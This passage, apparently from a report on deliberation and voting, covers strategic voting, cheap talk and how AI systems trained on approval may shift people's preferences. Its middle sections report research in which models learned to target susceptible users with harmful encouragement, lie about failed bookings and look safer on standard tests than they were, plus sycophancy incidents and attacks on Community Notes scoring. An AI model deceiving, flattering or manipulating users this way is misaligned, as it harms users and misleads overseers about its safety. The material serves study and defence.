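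The worst case is much less favourable, because a run-off ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 20 people each get 2 points if their first choice wins, 1 for their second and 0 for their third. Seven rank the options A, C, B, seven rank them B, A, C, two rank them C, A, B and four rank them C, B, A. A and B tie with seven votes each, and A wins the tie-break. C's supporters then switch one by one, and the lead passes back and forth until B is ahead of A by 10 votes to 9. The one person still voting for C prefers B to A, so has no reason to switch. Total welfare falls from 23 points to 18, because nine people put B last and only four put A last. Kavner and Xia proved that the largest possible loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. The average gain is only guaranteed to exceed some fixed total, which could be tiny for each person in a large group.

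The average result also assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which is implausible for real groups. In a follow-up, *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), Kavner and Xia considered electorates in which only four of the six possible rankings of three options occur. With an even number of voters, revision lowers average welfare if the two most common rankings each have a probability above 0.4, and raises it if both are below 0.4. With an odd number, revision always raises average welfare. They describe the evidence from human experiments and simulations as inconclusive so far. A convener therefore can't justify showing interim results by claiming that strategic revision will improve the decision. Even if it does, the final votes are a poor record of what people wanted, so the convener should keep the first-round answers.

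### Lying to an adaptive questioner

In iterative voting, people can take back an earlier vote. An adaptive interview gives them less freedom, because they answer only the questions they are asked and their answers have to stay consistent. In *Lie on the Fly*, Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) tested how much voters can still lie. In their model, a program repeatedly picks one voter, tells them which options could still win, and asks which of two options they prefer. It stops when only one option can still win. The winner is chosen by Borda score: an option gets more points the higher each voter ranks it, and the option with the most points wins.

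Suppose a voter's true order is A, B, C, but A can no longer win. The program asks whether they prefer A or B. An honest answer gives A 3 points, B 2 and C 1, so B gains one point on C. If the voter says they prefer B, the order becomes B, A, C, and B gains two points on C.

The voters in the model lie only if the lie might improve the result and can't make it worse, assuming that everyone else is honest. They also change their stated ranking as little as possible, so that it limits their later answers less. Naamani-Dery and colleagues proved that such a lie must keep the possible winners in their true order and place more options that can't win between two of them. Voters therefore can't lie safely when asked to compare two possible winners. The researchers used this result to design a "careful" program, which asks only such questions for as long as it can.

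Naamani-Dery and colleagues ran simulations with real rankings of sushi, T-shirt designs and university courses, using groups of 4 to 100 voters who lied whenever they found a safe opportunity. On average, voters lied in only about 0.3% to 0.5% of their answers. But when the program chose questions at random, these lies changed the winner in 9% to 16% of runs, depending on the data. Naamani-Dery's team calls the effect low, but a council might not accept a wrong result in one out of ten consultations.

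The careful program reduced both the lying and its effect on the winner when questions were otherwise random. The paper concludes that this program needs more questions, but the test results are less clear. With an efficient way of choosing questions, the careful program made no significant difference to the number needed, and with random questions it shortened the process on three of the four data sets. The simulated voters took no risks and didn't plan ahead. Real participants might lie more boldly, or miss opportunities to lie.

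The same study describes hiding interim results as one of the better protections against manipulation, though not a foolproof one. A voter who doesn't know that A can no longer win can't tell that ranking it lower is safe. But hiding the results also deprives participants of information they could have learned from.

Someone who does plan ahead might answer falsely to influence later questions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this for programs that recommend content to keep people engaged. Suppose a person wants calm music for work but listens for 30 minutes whenever the program plays a favourite singer, and only 10 when it plays calm music. The program will keep choosing the singer unless the person turns the singer down more than two-thirds of the time. Each refusal means less enjoyment now but better suggestions later, so only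 people who look far enough ahead will do it. A small extra action that signals dislike, such as an additional click, makes this easier.

These refusals are strategic, but they correct the program's mistaken estimate of the person's preferences. A resident might similarly skip questions about hospitals to get more about prevention. The convener could avoid the problem by letting people say directly which topics they want to discuss.

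### Argument before a vote

Participants can also mislead one another in discussion. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct penalty, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative. If everyone on a panel wants the same thing, a nurse who knows that few people turn up for screening has no reason to hide it. But a speaker who wants a different decision from the listeners may have a reason to mislead them.

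*Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) describes a committee that debates two options and then votes. Each member knows their own bias exactly and has unreliable information about which option is better by a standard that all of them accept. The voting rule affects whether members share this information honestly during the debate.

An example with an invented jury shows why. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each of the three jurors has one private clue that is right 80% of the time. "Ready" jurors want to convict if at least two of the three clues point to guilt, while "cautious" jurors want to convict only if all three do. Anna is a ready juror, and her clue points to innocence. Each of the other two is equally likely to be ready or cautious, and both will report their clues honestly and believe what Anna says.

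Suppose a conviction has to be unanimous, and Anna falsely says that her clue points to guilt. If both other clues point to guilt, she wants a conviction, and her lie will persuade any cautious juror to convict. Otherwise she wants an acquittal, and can get one by voting against conviction. The lie helps her 12% of the time, and it never hurts her because she can veto a conviction.

If two votes out of three are enough, she loses that protection. The lie now helps only when both others are cautious and have guilty clues, which happens 4% of the time. It backfires 8% of the time, when both others are ready and exactly one has a guilty clue, because they then think there are two guilty clues and convict against her wishes. If she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, she will tell the truth.

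*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) proves a general version of this. Under unanimity, fully honest debate is possible only if everyone knows that all members would always agree once they had the same information. Whenever honest debate is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under any other voting rule, but the reverse isn't true. Jurors who understand Anna's incentive will stop believing claims like hers, so the group loses information even if nobody is fooled.

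Their other main result is that fully honest debate requires some uncertainty about what the members want. If Anna knew that both others were cautious, she could lie safely under majority rule too, since they would never convict on two clues. A convener who publishes each person's position after the first round can remove this uncertainty, and may therefore make second-round arguments less honest.

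The result applies to any convener who looks for a text everyone can accept, because that gives every participant a veto. It shows that honesty can be in people's interest under majority rule, not that they will be honest. According to *Deliberative Voting*, American juries almost always have to be unanimous in murder trials, while 30 state courts accept jury majorities of between two-thirds and seven-eighths in civil cases.

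### What can restore honesty

Others can check much of what people say in a deliberation, so it isn't cheap talk. Suppose the jurors have documents instead of private clues. Anna can't produce a document pointing to guilt if she doesn't have one, so she can only withhold the one pointing to innocence. Later theoretical work found that checkable evidence reverses both results. Unanimity becomes the best rule for getting people to disclose what they know, and uncertainty about their preferences no longer helps.

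Silence is easier to interpret under unanimity. A cautious juror can block a conviction anyway, so they gain nothing by hiding evidence of guilt. The others can therefore assume that anyone who stays silent is hiding evidence of innocence, and Anna's silence won't help her. Under majority rule, a silent juror might be a juror ready to convict who is hiding evidence of innocence, or a cautious one hiding evidence of guilt.

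Reputation can also discourage lying if the same people meet again and somebody checks their claims. Suppose a lie would move this year's budget 8 points towards what a panellist wants, with a 25% chance of discovery. If discovered, the panellist would lose 4 points of influence on every later decision. The expected loss is therefore 1 point per decision, so lying benefits them unless they expect more than eight further decisions. A member of a standing committee might expect that many, but a resident invited for three online sessions would not. Reputation can also prolong a lie, because someone who exaggerated in the first round may repeat the exaggeration to look consistent.

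Private answers make it harder for participants to learn one another's positions and adjust their votes or arguments in response. But they also weaken reputation as a deterrent to misreporting, because nobody can hold a person to an anonymous claim. A convener can get some of the benefits of both privacy and accountability by asking people to sign their factual claims and give evidence for them, while keeping their votes and scores secret.

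## When the learning system influences the preferences it learns

A program that drafts statements, picks arguments and asks follow-up questions may change people's preferences while learning them. If its developers train it on people's approval, they may be rewarding it for changing those preferences.

### The incentive argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers reward the system when people approve of what it produces.
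2. What the system produces can change what people approve of.
3. Training makes the system do more of whatever raises its reward.
4. Training can therefore favour changing people over serving them.

Suppose a mediator earns a point for each resident who approves its draft on the health budget, and someone who wants 60% for prevention rejects a draft that allocates 30%. The mediator could earn that point with a better draft, or with an introduction that leaves this person content with 30%. If such introductions win approval more often, training will make them more common, even though no developer intended it.

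The first premise holds for many systems, although approval is seldom their only training objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rewards ChatGPT in training for correct, helpful and safe answers as well as for answers that users like. The Habermas Machine fits the premise more closely, because its researchers trained the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly.

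Discussion can change people's preferences, so a program's contributions to it probably sometimes do too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a loop in which people choose content that suits their interests, the content alters those interests, and the altered interests guide the next choice. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions about hospital waiting times may care about waiting times, or may just be following up on its earlier replies. The loop doesn't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it.

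The third premise needs the most qualification. Training can reinforce only behavior that the system happens to try, and changing someone's mind is often slower and less reliable than giving them what they asked for. An easier way to win approval is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with people or flattering them even when they are wrong. Sycophancy exploits a taste for agreement that people already have, and need not change any preference. Evidence that training on approval produces sycophancy therefore supports the third premise but not the whole argument.

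### A reward function that can change

Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, *s* is the situation, *a* is the system's action and *θ* is the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. In slightly simplified form:

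score for the action = *R*(*s*, *a*, *θ*)

next *s* and next *θ* = the outcome of a random process that depends on the current *s*, *a* and *θ*

In the standard model, an action changes only the situation, but here it can also change *θ* and therefore the scores the person gives to later actions.

In the simplest example, a program can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently scores each such item at −100, but would score it at +100 after becoming a conspiracy theorist. If the program adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the first item brings the total to −100, the second returns it to zero, and from the third onwards the program has a net gain from converting him.

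A two-round example shows how the choice of briefing can depend on whose scores count. In each round, a program sends a resident one briefing on the health budget, which is either balanced or argues only for hospitals. At first, the resident would score a balanced briefing 5 out of 10 and a one-sided one 3. Reading a one-sided briefing permanently turns the resident into a partisan, who scores one-sided briefings 9 and balanced ones 2. Without the program, the resident would have read only a partisan newspaper and become a partisan by the second round. A balanced briefing in the first round prevents that change.

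The convener could judge the briefings by the resident's initial preferences, their current preferences when each briefing arrives, or their final preferences after both rounds. The convener could also use the resident's anticipated preferences, which are those the resident would have had in each round without the program.

| Briefings sent | Initial | Current | Final | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
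| Balanced, balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Balanced, one-sided | 8 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| One-sided, balanced | 8 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| One-sided, one-sided | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

Two balanced briefings are best by this resident's initial preferences, but only because the resident started out open-minded. Someone who started as a partisan would get one-sided briefings indefinitely, even if they later changed their mind. Serving initial preferences can also mean pushing a person into a change they will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A program that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

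Under current preferences, the program accepts a 3 in the first round to get a 9 in the second. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise total clicks come closest to this criterion. Final preferences give the program an even stronger incentive, because the resident's dislike of the first briefing no longer counts. This criterion is attractive because hindsight is often better informed, but here the program has shaped the hindsight. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity between this criterion and chatbot training in which people rate an answer after reading it.

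If the program is judged by anticipated preferences, it sends a one-sided briefing in the second round, because the newspaper would otherwise have made the resident a partisan by then. But the resident has read a balanced briefing, is not a partisan, and would score the one-sided briefing 3. This criterion also does not reward the program for helping people reach better views than they would have reached alone.

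We cannot tell from the scores which criterion is right. Piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves could produce the same scores as the one-sided briefings, yet many parents would welcome that change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob and conclude that any choice of criterion involves a value judgment.

They compare eight criteria and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows only plans that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. For Bob, that leaves only doing nothing, because his two versions disagree about the conspiracy content. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows exactly what people want and how each action will change them, but a real convener knows neither.

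### Systems that look one step ahead

A common objection is that a system has no incentive to change people if it optimises each output separately, because it never counts the later rewards. The example partly supports this. A program that considers only the first round and the resident's current preferences sends the balanced briefing, which scores 5 instead of 3. Carroll and colleagues also prove that planning ahead can create the incentive. In their theorem, a person has two possible states of mind and can switch only once. If switching would raise the person's average score in the long run, a program that maximises total current scores will cause the switch, as long as it plans far enough ahead.

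But the objection holds only if people score an output before it affects them, and in practice they usually rate it after reading it. If the resident rates the one-sided briefing after it has made them a partisan, they will give it a 9, and a program that plans only one step ahead will send it.

A program that plans only one step ahead can also overlook the later harm of its influence. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A short-sighted program chooses that headline every time, whereas one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait. Limiting a mediator to one step offers little protection against manipulation, because participants read the framing and arguments in its drafts before they rate them.

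### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Some influence is welcome. *Persuasion* gives people reasons they can examine, such as the cost of screening and the number of deaths it prevents. A *nudge* makes one option easier to choose without removing the others, for example by starting a slider at 30%. Most people object to *manipulation*, but theorists disagree about what it is.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation requires the influence to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject this requirement, as Benn and Lazar had before them, because people can know how a trick works and still fall for it. They describe manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing a person's preferences without that person's permission. *Recognising the importance of preference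 change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) includes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

The definitions give different verdicts on the same conduct:

| Influence on a resident | Is it hidden? | Does it bypass reflection? | Would the person reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An openly frightening film about cancer | No | Yes | Some would |
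| Sound arguments chosen to fit a secret profile of the resident | Yes | No | Many probably would |
| A slider that starts at 30%, with a note explaining why | No | Partly | Few probably would |

Defenders of nudges say that nudges guide people towards their own goals without changing them. They distinguish nudges from "sludge", such as needless forms that discourage people from doing what is good for them. Franklin and colleagues object that behaviour also shapes preferences. Someone who accepts the slider's 30% this year may come to think of 30% as the normal share, so changing the presentation can change what they want.

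Definitions of manipulation that require a deliberate act fit a trained program badly, because it may influence people in ways that nobody planned. A convener can instead ask whether people would reject a change in their preferences, without deciding what the program or its developers intended. The answer may depend on when people are asked, since someone who has changed gradually may no longer object once the change is complete. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually moves people towards what suits its owner and then appears merely to give them what they want.

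### Preferences about preferences

A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. For example, someone may enjoy angry posts about the health service but wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system has to know people's meta-preferences to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because the same recommendation can cause either. People may also care how they are persuaded. A resident may be happy for evidence to move them from 60% to 45% but resent flattery that moves them to the same figure.

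Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for their consent before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred, so that they can say whether they accept them as their own.

This depends on good predictions, which are hardest to make for the slow changes that matter most. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then obtain their consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a system could shift them. Franklin and colleagues point out that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A resident who vaguely feels that they ought to care more about prevention may still have good reasons for wanting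 more hospital beds.

People asked about their meta-preferences may make up an answer on the spot or follow the wording of the question, as they may when asked about any preference. The test probably works best when the convener asks concrete questions before the program has any contact with the participants. If the resident in the two-round example had said in advance, "keep showing me both sides even if I lose interest in one", that would have ruled out the two one-sided briefings that current and final preferences favour.

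### A budget for influence

Another approach limits the amount of change without judging each change separately. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose comparing people's preferences under the system with those they would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. For each time *t*:

gap(*t*) = distance between the expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

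The designer sets a budget *B* that the sum of the gaps must not exceed and a cap *δ* on each gap.

Suppose residents' average ideal share would stay at 30% for three rounds without a mediator, but with one it is 32%, then 34%, then 37%. The gaps are 2, 4 and 7 points, or 13 in total. With a total budget of 15 points and a cap of 5 per round, the mediator stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in the third round.

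The formulas have three problems. The cap limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A sudden move of 5 points therefore passes, while a very gradual move of 7 fails. A lasting change counts against the budget again in every round, so a resident who moves by 3 points and stays there for ten rounds uses up 30 points of it. Because the gap compares expected preferences, it is zero for a program that is equally likely to push someone up or down by 20 points. A designer could fix these problems by measuring the change in each round and the full range of possible results.

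Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose the average ideal share is 30% among residents who receive nothing, 36% among those who read a neutral briefing, 40% among those who talk to a human facilitator and 41% among those who use the mediator. The mediator's influence is then 11 percentage points relative to receiving nothing, 5 relative to the briefing and 1 relative to the facilitator. Only the first exceeds a cap of 5 points.

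Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that a program for education might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For a public consultation, the neutral briefing seems the most defensible baseline, because the convener wants residents to learn the facts anyway. But whoever writes the briefing influences that baseline.

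The limit also treats good and bad changes alike. A resident whose preferences shift after learning the true cost of screening uses as much of the budget as one whose preferences shift equally far after coming to believe a false cost. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate rule that the system must not increase people's factual errors. They give no values for the limits and have not tested the method on people. With many users, it also becomes harder to find a comparison group the mediator hasn't influenced, since people who never used it may hear its arguments from those who did. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) has begun to extend the analysis from single users to whole populations, including how people are connected.

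### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early experiment on the third premise. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked for emotional support while tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In others, they wanted to book a trip, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked political questions.

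When the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. This happened even though the training looked only one or two steps ahead.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the emotional-support setting susceptible. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the researchers removed hints from the descriptions that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Average ratings and random spot checks could easily miss behaviour that affects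 so few users. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also stayed about the same as before training.

Two remedies only partly worked. The researchers first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about failed bookings to the subtler fault of talking users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

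The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that training can find and exploit a weakness in the feedback when one exists, as the third premise requires. It supports the second premise much less, because the users' tastes stayed fixed in most settings. The advice changed what users did, and through that how they rated later replies, only in the setting on harmful choices. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

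They also explain why paid raters are harder to exploit. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A mediator, however, reads each participant's opinion before that person rates its drafts. If developers kept retraining the mediator on those ratings, it would have the information it needs to treat susceptible people differently.

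### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, were made at the same time, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

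Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. Asking people whether they approve of a model will not reveal a fault that makes them approve of it more. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

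### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, so that the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn the reward *r*₁ and all correcting answers earn *r*₀. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

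new odds = old odds × exp(*β* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀))

Here *β* is how strongly training pushes the model towards higher rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement receives a reward one point higher than correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 54% with *β* = 1 and to 76% with *β* = 2. If correction receives the higher reward by one point instead, training with *β* = 1 lowers the rate to 14%. More training on approval therefore makes a model more or less sycophantic depending on what people reward.

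To find out whether reward models more often give higher scores to agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues produced 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it for each of a set of factual questions, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

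Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would bring the rate back to 30%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy already present before training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

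They also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments both wrote an opinion and rated drafts based on it. A mediator is supposed to reflect people's values, so a general penalty for agreeing with them would defeat its purpose. But it may also repeat their factual errors. If several residents believe that screening costs twice as much as it does, a draft with that figure may win more approval than one with the correct figure.

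### Effects on the people who use these systems

The best experimental evidence that sycophancy changes people's judgments comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people giving advice did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigned to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

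People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, they also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A developer training on these ratings would reward the version that had distorted people's judgment.

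In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, some participants were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The stated source made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Advice can therefore influence people even when they are told its source, and a label saying "written by AI" may offer little protection.

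These experiments support the second premise more directly than the simulations do, because they randomly assigned chatbots to real people. But they measured judgments and intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether the effects lasted or whether people's broader values changed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead. They used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without reading users' messages themselves. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't match their values. The severe form of each risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but was more common in those about relationships and lifestyle.

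In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score. They note that some people may want to defer to the chatbot, and that most of the flagged conversations show only a potential for harm. In some cases, though, users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These cases are close to the third definition of manipulation, influence that the person would reject, although nobody had set out to manipulate the users.

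Developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it directly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that after it added new training data, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and also improved on other subjects. These results measure the model's answers, so they don't show whether those answers still change what people want.

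## Manipulation by coordinated participants and by conveners

A strategyproof rule protects the result only if each person submits one report and the list of options is fair. But participants can open extra accounts, and the convener controls the list. A rule that prevents one person from gaining by lying may also fail when several people coordinate their reports.

In the health budget, the median of the five truthful reports (10, 20, 30, 40 and 60%) is 30%. The table shows how different kinds of interference affect it.

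| Kind of interference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One false report | The person at 60 reports 100. | 30% |
| Coordinated reports | The people at 40 and 60 both report 100. | 30% |
| False identities | The person at 60 opens two more accounts, and all three report 60. | 40% |
| Agenda control | The convener offers only 10, 40 and 60%, and 40% beats each of the others in a majority vote. | 40% |

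The median resists coordination because only the people at 10, 20 and 30 can raise it, and all three would dislike the result. The two people at the top would have to persuade one of them, perhaps by promising their vote on another decision. Many other rules are easier to manipulate through coordination. In the earlier election, draft C won under the Schulze method once two people changed their rankings together. Extra accounts can shift even the median, and with four of them the person at 60 gets exactly 60%.

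### How a bridging rule scores support

Bridging rules, which favour items supported by people who usually disagree, should make coordination harder because one side can't win by numbers alone. X, formerly Twitter, uses such a rule for Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts that may be misleading and rate one another's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. An early version simply required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", which left it open to coordinated abuse. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that replaced it:

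predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *μ* is how favourable ratings are in general, and *iᵤ* is how lenient the rater is. *fᵤ* and *fₙ* place the rater and the note on a line that usually corresponds to political left and right, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides. *iₙ* is the note's general helpfulness, the support that sides and leniency don't explain. The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings. X displays a note if *iₙ* reaches 0.40.

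If two notes had the same support as the two Polis statements in the earlier example, 95% of the 80 people on one side and 10% of the 20 on the other would find note A helpful, and 70% of each side would find note B helpful. If the program has placed the sides at −1 and +1 and all the raters have average leniency, it in effect draws the best straight line through each note's ratings. The line's slope is the note's side, and its height halfway between the two groups, minus *μ*, is the note's general helpfulness. With *μ* at 0.17, a typical value on X, A scores 0.525 − 0.17 = 0.355 and B scores 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53.

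The program also penalises large values, and penalises general helpfulness five times as heavily as sides, so it attributes ratings to sides wherever it can. These penalties lower A's score to about 0.30 and B's to about 0.43, so only B reaches 0.40, although A has more supporters.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the bridging rule in a survey. Republicans found its notes more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3. This is good evidence that the rule finds notes with wider appeal, but the survey didn't test it against people trying to manipulate it.

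### Raters who work together

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm often left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, and over 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency.

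They then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one side and otherwise rated honestly. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes on the targeted side, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The share needed depended on the honest raters, and in the most vulnerable case 5% was enough to block 90% of the targeted notes.

Bad raters who marked down helpful notes from both sides, without coordinating, did even more damage. When they made up about 12% of all raters, they stopped the algorithm from publishing any helpful notes. The algorithm ignores raters whose ratings match its verdicts less than two-thirds of the time, but by then the bad raters were influencing the verdicts enough to pass this filter.

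Real bad raters would not know exactly how helpful each note was, as the simulated ones did. On X, 5% of raters would also be a very large conspiracy, about 58,000 of the 1.15 million accounts in the published data. In a consultation with 550 respondents, like one phase of Camden's, 5% would be 28 people, although the percentage may not hold for a group that small.

Real ratings show how opposition can build up after a result becomes public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between 2022 and 2024. X recalculates scores as ratings arrive, and 30.2% of these notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Displaying a note raised the number of ratings by 39% at once. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. This split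 was widest for the notes that later disappeared.

The usual opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings these opponents gave after display, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality. This is plausible, but leaving out a note's critics would raise its score even if the critics were right. They acknowledge that their data can't separate coordination from ordinary partisan disagreement. A convener who publishes an interim result may have the same problem, because the result can attract people with strong views who had not taken part before.

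### Manufactured agreement

Coordinated accounts can also manipulate bridging, because the program infers an account's side only from how that account has rated other notes, and its owner chooses those ratings. A group of accounts can rate other notes as if they were on opposing sides, then all support the same note. The formula will treat this as agreement across a divide.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used X's published data from January 2025 to estimate how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median could cross the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, assuming the accounts adding them could take up any position found among real raters. The figure was 7.0% within the narrower range of positions that simulated accounts actually reached.

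The risk was concentrated among notes with middling scores. Fewer than ten ratings could lift 27% to 32% of all notes below the 0.40 threshold over it, but at most 1% of the notes in the lowest quarter and none of those with scores low enough for the label "not helpful". Selvam and colleagues also found that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which no rating system should allow.

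These figures cover only the core formula, not X's other defences or the ratings that a note attracts once it is displayed, which might push it back down. The experiments used copies of the data, not the live platform. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam is a former intern on the same team. They know the system well but have a stake in its reputation. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the calculations.

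X already looked for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculated scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and required at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The last requirement adds little protection here, because accounts that imitate disagreement supply ratings from both sides. Selvam and colleagues designed a further check that X now uses. X asks some contributors to rate notes, then recalculates each note's score from only those ratings. If the new score differs too much from the score from all ratings, the note stays hidden.

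Attackers can't choose whom X asks, so they need many more accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors, an attack would need a hundred times as many accounts. The estimate comes from a simple cost model and doesn't show how well the check works against real attackers. Polis also works out people's groups from their votes alone, so its bridging statements could in principle rest on the same kind of false agreement.

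### False accounts and automated respondents

Platforms differ in how strictly they check identities. X requires contributors to verify a phone number. Polis usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it may count as several participants, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations.

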